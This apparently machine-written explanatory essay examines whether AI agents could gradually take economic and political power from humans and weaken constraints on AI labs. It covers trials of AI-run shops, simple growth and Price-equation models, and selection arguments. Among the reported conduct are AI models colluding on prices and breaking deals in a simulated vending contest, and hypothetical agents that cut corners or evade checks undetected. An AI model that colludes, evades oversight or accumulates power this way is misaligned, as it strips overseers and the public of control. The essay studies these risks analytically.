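# Would AI agents win economic and political power from humans, and could human safety measures survive it?

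## What it would mean for AI agents to win power

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and acts through software, money or machines with little supervision. Some researchers think that such agents could come to hold most economic and political power without any uprising. They reason that people compete for money and influence, and those who hand decisions to a capable agent do better than those who do not, so people hand over more and more decisions. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call the outcome gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose influence over the economy, culture and the state by small steps. The idea reached general news in October 2026 with CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*. The idea matters for policy because the people who write rules for AI laboratories assume they can enforce them.

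As a series of premises, the argument runs as follows.

1. Competition rewards capability. Firms, parties and states that act more capably gain money and influence. For this to hold, customers, voters and investors must be able to recognise better performance and be free to move to it.
2. AI agents become more capable than people at earning money and at governing. Skill at programming or in examinations is not enough. The agents must do better at the whole job, including the parts that involve suppliers, staff, courts and voters.
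3. People and organisations that delegate decisions to AI agents outgrow those that do not. The gain from delegating must exceed the cost of the agents' mistakes, and the law must let the delegators keep it.
4. Power thus passes to the agents. The delegators' growth is not yet a transfer of power, since they may still be able to take the decisions back. They must lose that ability in practice.
5. Constraints on AI developers that rest on human power then fail. This follows only for constraints that work through something people have lost, such as the money to pay inspectors or the authority to close a data centre.

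*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a paper on how AI assistants can disempower their users, predicts that humans will compete with human-AI teams before they compete with autonomous agents. If a lawyer loses clients to another lawyer who uses an AI agent, those clients have still gone to a human. Evidence that people gain from delegating to AI agents therefore supports the third premise but doesn't settle the fourth.

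*Gradual disempowerment*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, describes how power could pass to AI agents even if everyone delegates willingly and the agents do as they are told. A corporate board tries to change direction against the advice of its AI systems, and the share price plummets because the AI had the better strategy. Government officials find that they no longer understand the systems behind key services well enough to change them successfully. The board still has all its legal rights and can overrule the AI if it accepts the fall in share price. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that people routinely delegate while keeping ways to alter objectives, rules and authority, and that the existential concern begins when they lose those ways permanently. By that standard, the falling share price is a pressure towards disempowerment, but disempowerment itself begins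 when overruling the AI would bankrupt the firm or when nobody is left who could run it.

### Three outcomes under one phrase

"AI agents win" can mean that AI agents own assets and hold authority, that humans own the assets while AI agents make the decisions, or that a few humans use AI agents to win power. A shop in San Francisco helps distinguish these meanings. Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents in real businesses, opened Andon Market in April 2026 with an agent called Luna as manager. According to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, the owners gave Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of turning a profit. Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired staff. It also muddled the schedules and placed large, unnecessary orders.

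Owning an asset means having the legal claim to it, while controlling it means deciding how it is used. Luna, the AI at Andon Market, has much of the control over the shop but owns none of it. Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs formally employs the two shop workers, with guaranteed pay and full legal protections. The shop's website nevertheless advertises the city's "first AI-owned boutique" and attributes a motto to "Luna, Owner". This is wrong about who holds the lease and the money, and people could easily make the same mistake about larger companies.

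An AI agent such as Luna would own assets and hold authority only if it held the lease and the bank account in its own right, kept the profit, and could not be dismissed. Legal scholars already discuss steps in that direction. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes "A-corps", corporations that AI systems would run. It answers the objection that they would hasten gradual disempowerment partly on the grounds that humans will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. That may be right, but it assumes that humans would keep political power while losing economic power, which Kulveit and colleagues doubt.

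Humans currently own Andon Market, while an AI agent makes the decisions. Larger cases may follow. PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO* (2026) describes a plan by the startup Skyfall to buy a company and give an AI real authority to try to double its revenue. Such an owner still collects the profit and can close the business. How much power the owner has kept depends on whether anyone else, human or AI, could take over the management.

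Suppose one person owns ten thousand such shops and no longer needs any human managers. Power has moved from the managers to the owner, and the AI agents hold none of it, so the fourth premise, read literally, would be false. Everybody else could still lose as much as if the agents had taken over, and constraints on laboratories could fail just as thoroughly, particularly if the few winners own the laboratories. Evidence that wealth is becoming more concentrated therefore fits some humans winning power from others at least as well as it fits AI agents winning power from humans.

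### Agents, power and alignment

None of this requires an AI agent to have a mind like a person's. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compares seven definitions from computer science and identifies four properties: autonomy, efficacy (how far a system can change its surroundings), the complexity of its goals, and generality. The paper explicitly does not require mental states like those of humans. Autonomy, which it defines as the capacity to act without external direction or control, comes in degrees. Delegation does too, since an owner who approves every order has delegated less than one who reads the accounts once a year.

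In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2024) adopts Joseph Carlsmith's definition of power as, roughly, whatever helps many kinds of agents pursue many kinds of goals. Examples include money, computing technology, legal authority, force and influence over opinion. Bales distinguishes power-to, the capacity to do a broad range of things, from power-over, the ability to get others to do what they otherwise would not. If one party dominates another, meaning that it holds illegitimate power over them, the dominated party is disempowered by definition. But both parties can gain power-to at the same time. For example, a researcher who cures cancer gains wealth, and the patients gain years of life in which to do things.

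AI agents gaining power does not imply that humans lose it, because "power" is ambiguous. Carlsmith's definition concerns power-to, which one party can gain without anyone else losing any. Bales argues that human disempowerment follows only if one adds that AI systems acquire their power by taking scarce resources from people, or that they use it against people's interests. The competitive argument is easier to make for some kinds of power than for others. Humans and AI agents can both command more goods if the economy grows, but they cannot both hold the same parliamentary seat, share of the vote or controlling stake in a company.

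Bales distinguishes three kinds of loss. Humans suffer domination when AI systems hold illegitimate power over them, incapacitation when they lose the capacity to build a flourishing daily life, and disenfranchisement when they lack influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. One kind of loss can occur without the others. In one of Bales's scenarios, humanity keeps most of the Earth's resources and lives well there, while AI systems control the rest of the galaxy and decide what becomes of it. Gradual disempowerment mainly involves disenfranchisement, and people who live comfortably could barely notice it happening to them.

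Bales's paper is about takeover, in which AI systems actively seize power, and it closes with ten claims that bear on whether takeover would disempower humans. Several are demanding. One is that some systems will have broadly-scoped goals, which reach across long periods and large scales and never leave a system satisfied. Another is that force would serve AI systems better than peaceful trade. A third is that there is a "Goldilocks zone" of capability, in which AI systems are strong enough to control people but still weak enough to want human labour or fear human resistance. Bales considers the existing arguments for the strongest claims speculative and the matter unsettled. Radical disempowerment could follow even if some of the ten claims are false.

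The competitive argument does not depend on most of that list. It depends mainly on a claim that Bales makes almost in passing, that humans will voluntarily hand substantial power to goal-driven systems. The economy it describes may contain no agent that wants to rule. Bales mentions that many systems with narrow goals could together disenfranchise humanity without aiming to, but sets this possibility aside because it would need its own paper. However, if the agents have no ambitious goals and each faithfully serves an owner, it is harder to say that the agents have won anything, and the outcome is closer to rule by their owners.

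An AI system is aligned if it acts as the people it serves intend and in their interest. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines misalignment as a propensity to use capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms, and adds that the intentions may be those of a developer, a user, a community or society as a whole. The best-known arguments for human disempowerment depend on misalignment. In *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* (2024), Dung reasons that AI capable of disempowering humanity is practically possible by 2100, that incentives will lead someone to build it, that aligning it looks like a hard technical problem, and that a misaligned system would try to disempower humanity because doing so serves many different goals. If alignment were solved, Dung's argument would no longer hold. The competitive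 argument still would, because an agent perfectly loyal to one firm still helps that firm outgrow its rivals. Bengio and colleagues call this danger "passive loss of control", in which over-reliance on AI for important decisions undermines human control.

### Constraints on laboratories

Constraints on laboratories are rules and commitments that limit how AI developers train, test, use or release models. Some are voluntary. Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, which describe how they plan to manage risks as their models become more capable. Others are laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish such frameworks and to report incidents within 15 days, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026). A third kind restricts access to hardware. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has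 required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (the law firm Morrison Foerster, November 2026).

Each safety measure depends on a different human capacity. A voluntary framework binds a company as long as its managers, staff or customers care enough to insist on it. A law needs officials who can detect a breach and courts the company must obey. A chip licence needs a government that can find out where the chips are and who is using them. A shift of power to AI agents could therefore weaken one measure while another keeps working for years.

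### From Butler's letter to the agents of 2026

The worry that machines could win power from people predates the computer. The writer Samuel Butler, as *Babbage Meets Darwin* recounts, obtained a copy of Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* shortly after arriving in New Zealand. On 13 June 1863 a Christchurch newspaper, *The Press*, printed his letter *Darwin Among the Machines* under the pseudonym Cellarius. Butler proposed that usefulness to people does for machines what natural selection does for plants and animals. He argued that people would keep improving the machines that serve them, spend more and more of their lives tending machines, and end up as the inferior race. He expected machines to treat humans kindly, much as humans treat horses and dogs, because machines would depend on people for fuel, repair and reproduction. He claimed that reproduction would always stay in human hands,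 but also that machines might acquire the means to reproduce, because human interest lies in that direction and machinery already helps to make machinery. Butler's remedy was to destroy every machine at once, and he wrote that if people found this impossible, it would prove their servitude had already begun. The letter is playful in tone, but it already contains both the argument from competition and the main reply to it, that humans do the selecting.

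As of December 2026, AI agents, alone or in large teams, often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they write most of the leading laboratories' code. As recently as February, Bengio and colleagues had estimated that agents could reliably complete only tasks that take a programmer about half an hour. Agents have done worse at running businesses. Andon Labs put an agent built on Google's Gemini in charge of a Stockholm café, with a budget of $21,000. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that it arranged electricity, permits and wholesale accounts, then ordered 3,000 rubber gloves and tinned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. In about its first month the café took in $5,700 and spent more than $16,000, some of it on setup. Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business* describes a test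 in which the company gave an OpenAI model a live phone app, a bank account and 24 hours. The agent improved the code and searched for much of the day for a way to reach customers, but brought in no new revenue. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relayed a September report that the store, Andon Market, had no customers and was losing money fast.

These trials were small, and one lasted only a day. They are evidence against any claim that AI agents already out-earn people across a whole business, but none of them tested governing. They are weaker evidence about 2027, because stronger models have since appeared.

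### The opposing view

Critics of the argument hold that humans remain the binding constraint, the factor whose shortage sets the limit, so more capable AI agents change little by themselves. They give three reasons, and each applies to a different part of the argument.

One view is that AI agents are capital, like lorries or looms, so their growing productivity enriches the humans who own them. If Luna ever makes a profit, it will belong to the market's owners, who can also replace Luna with another model. Humans also hold public office, and voters decide who gets it. If ownership and office give people control, AI agents will not gain power however much work they do. This view is weakest in cases like the board in the 80,000 Hours story, whose directors keep all their legal rights but would lose a lot by using them.

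Humans also select among AI systems when they decide which ones to train, buy, copy and switch off. An agent that served itself at its customers' expense would soon lose them, so competition would reward usefulness to people rather than skill at getting one's own way. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argues that competitive pressure overwhelms this kind of choice. Buyers can also select only for what they can see, and 80,000 Hours worries about systems that advance measures of success that do not quite match what is good for people.

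Humans also limit how fast agents can gain power. Even the Stockholm café needed permits from officials, deliveries from wholesalers and human baristas. If hiring, licensing, building and winning trust take years however clever the agent is, people who delegate to agents will gain an advantage only slowly. Slow adoption does not stop a transfer of power, but it gives people time to see which decisions they are losing control of and to write rules while they can still enforce them.

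## How competition pushes people to hand decisions to AI agents

A company may hand its whole business to an AI agent over several years, through small steps that each look sensible, even if it would never do so all at once. Dan Hendrycks described such a case in a 2023 story that he labelled speculative. It begins with cheap, routine tasks. Companies already used AI for advertising and securities trading, and in the story they add administration and software development as the systems become cheaper and more capable. At first people check the output carefully. After months or years of finding nothing to correct, they drop the checks to save money.

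Companies then give AI agents vaguer tasks. In one of Hendrycks's examples, an AI system has spent a year writing successful advertisements from detailed descriptions, and the company realises it could just ask for a new campaign modelled on the old ones. An agent needs more resources and authority to pursue an open-ended goal than to follow detailed instructions, so companies give agents access to bank accounts, control over other AI systems, and the power to hire and fire. Firms and countries that refuse to delegate in this way lose out to those that do. Eventually agents make strategic decisions that chief executives and politicians used to make. Hendrycks also expects competition to favour selfish agents, but firms would have the same reasons to delegate even if every agent were obedient.

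Dropping the checks is risky because a clean record is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. Suppose an agent makes one large purchase a week and gets all 52 right in its first year. At the usual 95% confidence level, its true error rate could still be as high as about one in 18. The record also covers only that year's conditions. A manager may still be right to drop the checks if they cost more than the errors they would catch, but that depends on how much of the damage the company would pay for.

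### Why institutions have served people

Hendrycks's story explains why firms would delegate decisions to AI agents, and Kulveit and colleagues explain why this could hurt everybody else. They argue that economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well largely because they needed people. People sometimes steer these systems deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting a company, but much more of their influence is unintended. For example, people in rich countries can reliably buy coffee because they have money to spend, and they have money mainly because employers need their work. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and payments for labour have stayed at around 60% for over a century.

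If AI systems do the work instead, most people no longer earn wages, and they can't put pressure on anyone by striking. Kulveit and colleagues think society's dependence on human work is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it. Even regimes that treated people terribly needed them as workers and soldiers, which set some limit on how badly they could govern and still survive. Governments do spend heavily on pensioners, who do little paid work, but pensioners vote and other people's work pays for their pensions, so their case doesn't show what would happen if almost nobody's work were needed.

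The paper gives four reasons why firms would replace people:

- AI systems may come to make better and faster decisions about investments, suppliers and prices, so a firm that insists on strict human oversight falls behind.
- A firm can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power, whereas a human expert takes years to train.
- Employers of humans must pay minimum wages and social contributions and meet safety standards, and AI systems carry few equivalent costs.
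- Once people expect AI to take over a task, they invest less in learning it, which makes the takeover more likely.

Lawmakers created part of the cost advantage described in the third reason, and they could remove that part by taxing AI labour or regulating it as heavily as human labour. The fourth reason is harder to reverse, because a firm that wants to stop delegating to AI agents after ten years may find that few people still know how to do the job.

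Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and governments that resist these pressures to be displaced by those that don't. They also describe how a loss of human influence in one area could spread to others. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend some of that money on lobbying and shaping public opinion, which makes it harder for voters to protect their jobs. In the milder outcome, which the paper calls relative disempowerment, people grow richer but influence a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to afford land, energy and food because AI systems outbid them.

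The paper describes a scenario without giving it a probability or timetable, as EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026) points out. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, observes that they share an assumption of uninterrupted progress in AI. A simple example shows which numbers determine how quickly delegation displaces people.

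### Two firms in one market

Suppose two firms share a market. One requires a human to sign off on every important decision, starts with 95% of the market and grows 5% a year. The other delegates those decisions to AI agents, starts with 5% and grows 15% a year. The first firm starts 19 times as large, so the second catches up after *t* years, where (1.15/1.05)^*t* = 19. Solving gives *t* = ln 19 / ln(1.15/1.05), or about 32 years.

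The change is slow enough to overlook. After ten years, the delegating firm still has less than 12% of the market. By the time it overtakes the cautious firm, that firm has grown to nearly five times its original size, and its owners may feel that everything has gone well. This resembles relative disempowerment, in which one party gets richer while its share of the total shrinks.

The result changes a lot if the delegating firm grows faster, or if its agents' mistakes cost it part of its size each year:

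| Growth before errors | Yearly loss from errors | Growth after errors | Years to overtake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | none | 15% | 32 |
| 15% | 5% | about 9% | 74 |
| 15% | 10% | 3.5% | never |
| 50% | none | 50% | 8 |
| 50% | 10% | 35% | 12 |

The firm that grows 15% loses its whole advantage if errors shrink it by about 9% a year. The firm that grows 50% could lose almost 30% of its size to errors every year and still gain ground. Liability for mistakes can therefore discourage delegation when the gain is modest, but it would have to be enormous to discourage delegation to agents that are far better than people.

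Who pays for the errors also matters, because they slow the delegating firm only if the cost falls on that firm in particular. If customers or taxpayers absorb the cost, the firm keeps its 15% growth and wins in 32 years, however much harm it does. It also wins in 32 years if an insurance scheme charges both firms equally, because each then loses a tenth of its size per year and their relative growth is unchanged.

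Rare disasters are harder to account for than steady losses. A firm that grows 15% a year for ten years and then loses two-thirds of its size in one mistake has grown about 3% a year on average, less than the cautious firm. But until the mistake it looks like the winner, and by then its competitors may have copied it.

A law that requires human sign-off at both firms keeps their shares at 95% and 5% indefinitely. A law that binds only the large firm, perhaps because the small one is abroad or below a size threshold, backfires because it stops the large firm from responding while the small one grows.

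Without such a law, the cautious firm would be unlikely to wait 32 years. If it starts delegating after ten years, and this raises its growth to 15% too, market shares stop changing and neither firm displaces the other, but AI agents now make the important decisions across the whole market. Delegation can thus spread much faster through imitation than through the growth of the firms that delegate first. Some business advisers already recommend delegating to AI. In a book described in MIT Sloan's *‘No One Works Here’ urges firms to replace human bottlenecks*, Paul Cheek, who teaches at the school, argues that companies lose competitive ground by keeping humans in the loop on decisions that AI can make more efficiently.

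### Trials of AI-run businesses

Several small trials offer some evidence on whether delegating a whole business to an AI agent currently gives any advantage. In 2025, Andon Labs and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, let a version of Claude run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop consisted of a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, while Andon Labs staff restocked the shop.

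Anthropic reports that Claudius lost money. When a customer offered it $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online, it only said it would keep the request in mind. It sold tungsten cubes for less than it had paid. It offered Anthropic employees a discount even though they made up nearly all of its customers, then announced that it would abolish discount codes and brought them back within days. Anthropic still concluded that AI middle managers could plausibly arrive soon, because an imperfect agent only has to match human performance at a lower cost for companies to adopt it.

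In the second phase, newer models ran the shop with better software for tracking customers and costs, and loss-making weeks largely disappeared as the business expanded to New York and London. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) attributes much of the improvement to procedure, such as requiring Claudius to check prices and delivery times before quoting them. A second agent, Seymour Cash, acted as chief executive and was less useful. Discounts fell by about 80% after it arrived, but it approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. It ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses, which is a bad sign for plans to replace human checks with AI ones.

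People still checked some of the agents' decisions. Claudius had no access to a payment interface, so it had to ask a person before each purchase. When both agents were about to agree to a contract that fixed the future price of onions, an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. The profitable weeks are therefore evidence that agents and people can run a tiny shop together, but not that the shop would have done better without the people. Anthropic also changed the models, tools and instructions during the same period, so it is hard to tell how much each change contributed.

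A simulation can test agents for longer and without people stepping in to help. In Andon Labs's Vending-Bench 2, an agent runs a simulated vending machine for a year and must deal with dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and refund demands. Its score is the money it has at the end, averaged over five runs. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports on its page *Vending-Bench 2* that Andon Labs estimates a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000.

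In 2026, Andon Labs had three models compete on the same simulated street and let them email each other under pseudonyms. Claude Opus 5 earned the most, with an average final balance of $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). The $63,000 estimate doesn't account for such rivals, so the two figures are not directly comparable. The models also began to coordinate their prices, though OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol soon sold below the minimum price it had proposed. Real companies that fix prices face heavy penalties, so an owner who delegates pricing may unknowingly take on a legal risk.

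Andon Labs went from one vending machine to entire shops and cafés within about a year (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*). Its San Francisco store, Andon Market, tested the last step in Hendrycks's story, the power to hire and fire. In August 2026, the store dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that the agent, Luna, had written the attendance policy and then lost track of it. For months, Luna gave the worker warnings and arranged extra training. It recommended dismissal only after staff at Andon Labs told it to look up its own rules and reconsider whether the worker was a good fit. Humans then reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. A co-founder of Andon Labs thought a human boss would have fired the worker much sooner.

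By then, the store had made sales but no profit. The company's Stockholm café has done poorly too. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that the café records fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that on many days it pays at least as much to use the AI model as it takes in. Hendrycks assumes in his story that agents are cheaper than people, but in a business this small, the agent's running costs alone can exceed what it earns.

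These trials don't support the idea that a firm adds ten percentage points to its annual growth by delegating everything. However, a shop with hardly any customers is a poor test of management, and Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, an older model than the winner of the simulated contest. Most companies can also delegate only some decisions, starting with the ones agents handle best.

### Delegation in ordinary companies

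In countries that collect the data, 20.2% of firms used AI in 2025, up from 8.7% two years earlier, according to OECD figures in the World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026). Firms that use AI don't necessarily delegate decisions to it, since the term covers both a firm whose staff draft emails with a chatbot and one whose agents order stock without human approval.

Ben Armstrong and Julie Shah of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied more than twenty companies in healthcare, retail, finance and manufacturing with colleagues. Armstrong and Shah (2026) report in *Humans in the Loop* that workers moved from carrying out tasks to supervising them. Some customer service staff, for example, now oversee a bot's conversations with customers instead of talking to customers themselves. This fits the early part of Hendrycks's story, in which people still check the output.

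The same study found that companies made very different choices about how to use AI, and concluded that employers have substantial discretion. This is evidence against the strongest version of the competitive argument, in which rivals leave a firm no choice, but it is weaker evidence about the future. According to MIT Sloan, the researchers interviewed executives, managers and employees between 2023 and 2025. Agents were much less capable then, and competitors had had little time to pull ahead. In the two-firm example, too, the cautious firm is comfortable for a decade.

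For *Working with AI* (2026), Anthropic interviewed people at 58 companies that use Claude. They described few layoffs but reduced hiring, and said that the most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around it. Anthropic sells AI and was interviewing its own customers, so the sample probably leans towards firms for which AI works well. If the pattern is general, reorganisation matters more for power than the number of jobs does, because a firm that has rebuilt its departments around AI has to rebuild them again before it can stop using it.

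Outside experiments, agents are also getting access to money. In October 2026 Anthropic introduced an app in which Claude acts for professionals and small business owners and can buy supplies (PYMNTS, *Anthropic’s New AI Agent Purchases Business Supplies*, 2026).

Where people still approve an AI system's proposals, approval can become a formality. In the World Economic Forum article, the technology executive Tony Bader describes a recruiter who reads an AI-generated shortlist and a procurement director who sees suppliers already ranked by AI. Both have the final say, but the system has decided which options they notice. Official statistics would record a human decision in each case. Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue in a 2026 paper, summarised by EconoTimes, that people may also pay less attention when an agent repeatedly asks for approval, and that prolonged automation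 may erode the skills they need to supervise it.

Better measures would count the decisions people hand to AI. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of economic output, its role in major corporate decisions, how much cultural content it produces, and its use in policy and legal processes. Companies could also usefully track how often people reject an agent's recommendations and what happens to the business when they do. A very low rejection rate could mean that the agent is excellent or that nobody is reading its recommendations, so auditors would need to insert some bad ones to tell the difference.

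### Delegation in private life

People also hand personal decisions to AI, and researchers have studied this with much larger samples. *Who's in Charge?*, published in January 2026, used an automated, privacy-preserving tool to analyse 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude. It looked for conversations that could lead people to believe false things about reality, adopt moral judgements that weren't really their own, or act against their values. The most common severe risk, that of false beliefs about reality, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Rates were substantially higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle.

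Some users asked Claude for complete romantic messages, including when to send them, and came back after each reply for the next one. A few later regretted it and said the messages weren't their own. In conversations that users gave feedback on, moderate and severe cases appeared to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers don't know why. Different kinds of users may have started giving feedback, or people may have come to trust AI more.

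These numbers measure the potential for harm to a person's own beliefs and values, not how much power people have handed over. The study explicitly doesn't treat deference as harmful in itself, so a shopkeeper who lets Claude choose suppliers and is happy with the results would not count, though a million such shopkeepers would matter a great deal for the economy. The finding most relevant to competition is that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. If AI companies train their models to earn such ratings, or lose customers when they don't, competition between the companies will encourage people to defer even when doing so gives them no advantage over their own rivals.

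### Can owners still dismiss their agents?

People who delegate decisions may not lose power by doing so. Shareholders in large companies leave almost every decision to managers, and this is a sensible use of their power as long as the managers act in their interest and the shareholders can replace them. The same reasoning seems to apply to an AI agent if it is aligned and its owner can dismiss it.

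The trials so far support this objection. During Project Vend, staff voted on a name for the new chief executive agent. Claudius confused naming the agent with choosing a chief executive, and announced that an employee, Mihir, had been elected to run the business. The humans in charge took back control and installed the agent, Seymour Cash, as planned. At Andon Market, people can overrule Luna on any decision, and Andon Labs would lose little if it closed the shop.

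In a competitive market, however, a firm can dismiss one agent much more easily than it can stop delegating. The delegating firm in the example could replace its agent with another company's model and keep growing 15% a year. If it went back to human sign-off, its growth would fall to 5%, and its size relative to a rival that kept delegating would halve in less than eight years. Owners can therefore still choose between agents, but they fall further behind the longer they do without them. Being able to choose matters less if the available agents share the trait the owner objects to, as Claudius and Seymour Cash did.

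To dismiss an agent, an owner must also notice that something is wrong and have someone to take over. If people approve recommendations without reading them, they won't notice. If companies hire fewer beginners, fewer people will have the experience to take over in ten years. Companies could guard against this by occasionally having people run parts of the business themselves, as pilots practise flying without the autopilot. That costs money, so competition discourages it unless rivals have to spend the same.

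Aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions would not remove the difficulty either, as Kulveit and colleagues argue. Obedient agents can leave their owner in control while everybody else loses power, as with the owner of ten thousand shops. Even the owners may want to slow down but be unable to do so alone without falling behind their competitors. A law requiring every competitor to have a human approve decisions would let them all take decisions back without losing ground to one another.

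## Which traits competition favours among AI agents

Whether the AI agents on the market come to share the same faults depends partly on selection, the process by which some variants spread more than others, whether or not anyone intends it. Dan Hendrycks predicts that selection will favour selfish agents, meaning those whose behaviour spreads their own kind at others' expense, whatever their motives. A cuckoo that lays its eggs in another bird's nest is selfish in this evolutionary sense, even though it isn't trying to spread its genes.

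Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that natural selection works on anything that meets three conditions, alive or not. His argument challenges the reasoning of some optimists, who expected AI systems to lack any drive for dominance because, unlike people, they would not be products of natural selection (Boudry and Friederich, 2025, *The Selfish Machine*).

### Lewontin's conditions

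The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin set out the conditions in 1970, and Hendrycks argues that AI systems meet all of them.

1. Variation: individuals differ. AI agents differ in their goals, their knowledge and their skill at planning, and armies, companies and private users all want different things from them.
2. Heredity, which Hendrycks calls retention: later individuals resemble earlier ones. Developers often build a new model by modifying an old one. Even when they train a model from scratch, they reuse architectures, data and training exercises that worked before.
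3. Differing fitness: some variants spread faster than others. An AI system's fitness is roughly how much computing power and use it gets, and people give more of both to systems that are accurate, cheap and efficient.

Web browsers went through a similar process. Internet Explorer lost users as it became slow and incompatible with many websites, and Google Chrome did so well that its rivals copied it. Microsoft built Internet Explorer's successor on the same technology as Chrome.

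These conditions are easy to meet. Hendrycks lists languages, musical genres and car designs among the things that meet them. If AI agents meet them too, some of their traits will spread at the expense of others, but the conditions don't determine which. In an appendix, Hendrycks gives a stricter version, in which the trait itself must cause part of the difference in how much individuals spread. A trait can also become common just because it accompanies one that people want.

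### Why selfish agents might spread

Hendrycks bases his prediction on side-constraints, the rules an agent must obey while it pursues its goal. Suppose one company tells its agent not to break the law, and another tells its agent not to get caught breaking the law. The second agent can do everything the first can, and can also commit crimes that would go unnoticed. It may rarely do so, but when such a crime is profitable, it does better than its law-abiding rival. Its owner prospers, and other companies copy the agent.

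Having more options can hurt an agent only if it sometimes chooses badly or if other people can see what it could choose. Real agents misjudge their chances of getting caught, and one large fine can wipe out the profit from many small crimes. Other people also react to what an agent is able to do. A bank that requires two signatures for every large transfer has fewer options, and many depositors prefer it for that reason. Hendrycks's argument is therefore weaker the more easily customers can check which constraints an agent obeys.

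His definition of selfishness is also very broad. An AI system that automates a task and leaves people jobless has often behaved selfishly by his standard, and so has a chatbot so charming that its users would protest if the company shut it down. This makes his prediction easier to fulfil but less alarming. He says in the same appendix that selfishness doesn't entail power-seeking, self-preservation or collusion, because each can reduce an agent's fitness. For example, an agent that hoards resources may spread less than one that gives them to its copies. So even if competition selects for selfish agents, that alone wouldn't show that agents will gain power.

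### The Price equation

The Price equation, named after George Price, separates two reasons why a trait becomes more or less common. Individuals with the trait may spread faster or slower than the rest, and descendants may differ from their ancestors. In symbols:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w Δz)/w̄

In this equation, z is the value of the trait in an individual, w is the individual's fitness, and a bar marks an average over the population. Δz̄ is the change in the average trait from one generation to the next. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive if individuals with more of the trait tend to be fitter. In the last term, Δz is the difference in the trait between an individual's descendants and the individual, and E is also an average over the population.

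Suppose half of all agents cut corners (z = 1) and half don't (z = 0). Corner-cutters leave 1.2 copies each on average, and the others leave 1.0, so mean fitness (the average of w) is 1.1. The covariance of w and z is the average of their product (0.6) minus the product of their averages (1.1 × 0.5 = 0.55), or 0.05. Dividing by mean fitness gives 0.045. If copies are exact, the last term is zero, and the share of corner-cutters rises from 50% to 54.5% in one generation.

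If buyers instead punish corner-cutting, so that corner-cutters have a fitness of 0.9, the covariance is −0.025, mean fitness is 0.95, and the corner-cutters' share falls to 47.4%. Only the buyers' behaviour has changed from the first case. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) makes this point against Hendrycks, arguing that selection doesn't imply selfishness because the outcome depends on the selection pressures. The website Human Progress adds that those pressures currently favour friendly, cooperative AI.

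Small differences add up over generations. After ten generations, corner-cutters make up 86% of the population in the first case and 26% in the second. Ten generations would take a little over three years if each is a new model released every four months, but could pass in an afternoon if each is a new set of written instructions for an existing model.

Buyers can punish only the corner-cutting they notice. Suppose an agent that cuts corners has a fitness of 1.2 if it goes uncaught and 0.9 if it is caught. The average fitness of corner-cutters falls below 1.0 only if buyers catch more than two in three of them. If those caught leave no copies, catching slightly more than one in six is enough. Buyers can easily tell when a chatbot insults them, but they may never find out that an agent skipped a safety check.

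Developers can also change the last term of the equation by retraining successors. Suppose corner-cutting still gives agents an advantage, with a fitness of 1.2, but retraining removes the habit from one in ten of the corner-cutters' successors. The corner-cutters' share then falls from 50% to 49.1% in the first generation and eventually settles at 40%. To eliminate the trait, retraining would have to remove it from more than one in six of their successors in every generation. Developers can therefore hold back a trait that competition favours, but only if they keep retraining.

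### When AI systems design their successors

The Price equation describes one generation at a time. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, asks what happens over many generations if AI systems design their own successors. His model is a tree that starts with one program, and each program in it proposes successors with various probabilities. A program's fitness is the amount of computing power its descendants get. Humans decide this amount, but not which successors the program proposes.

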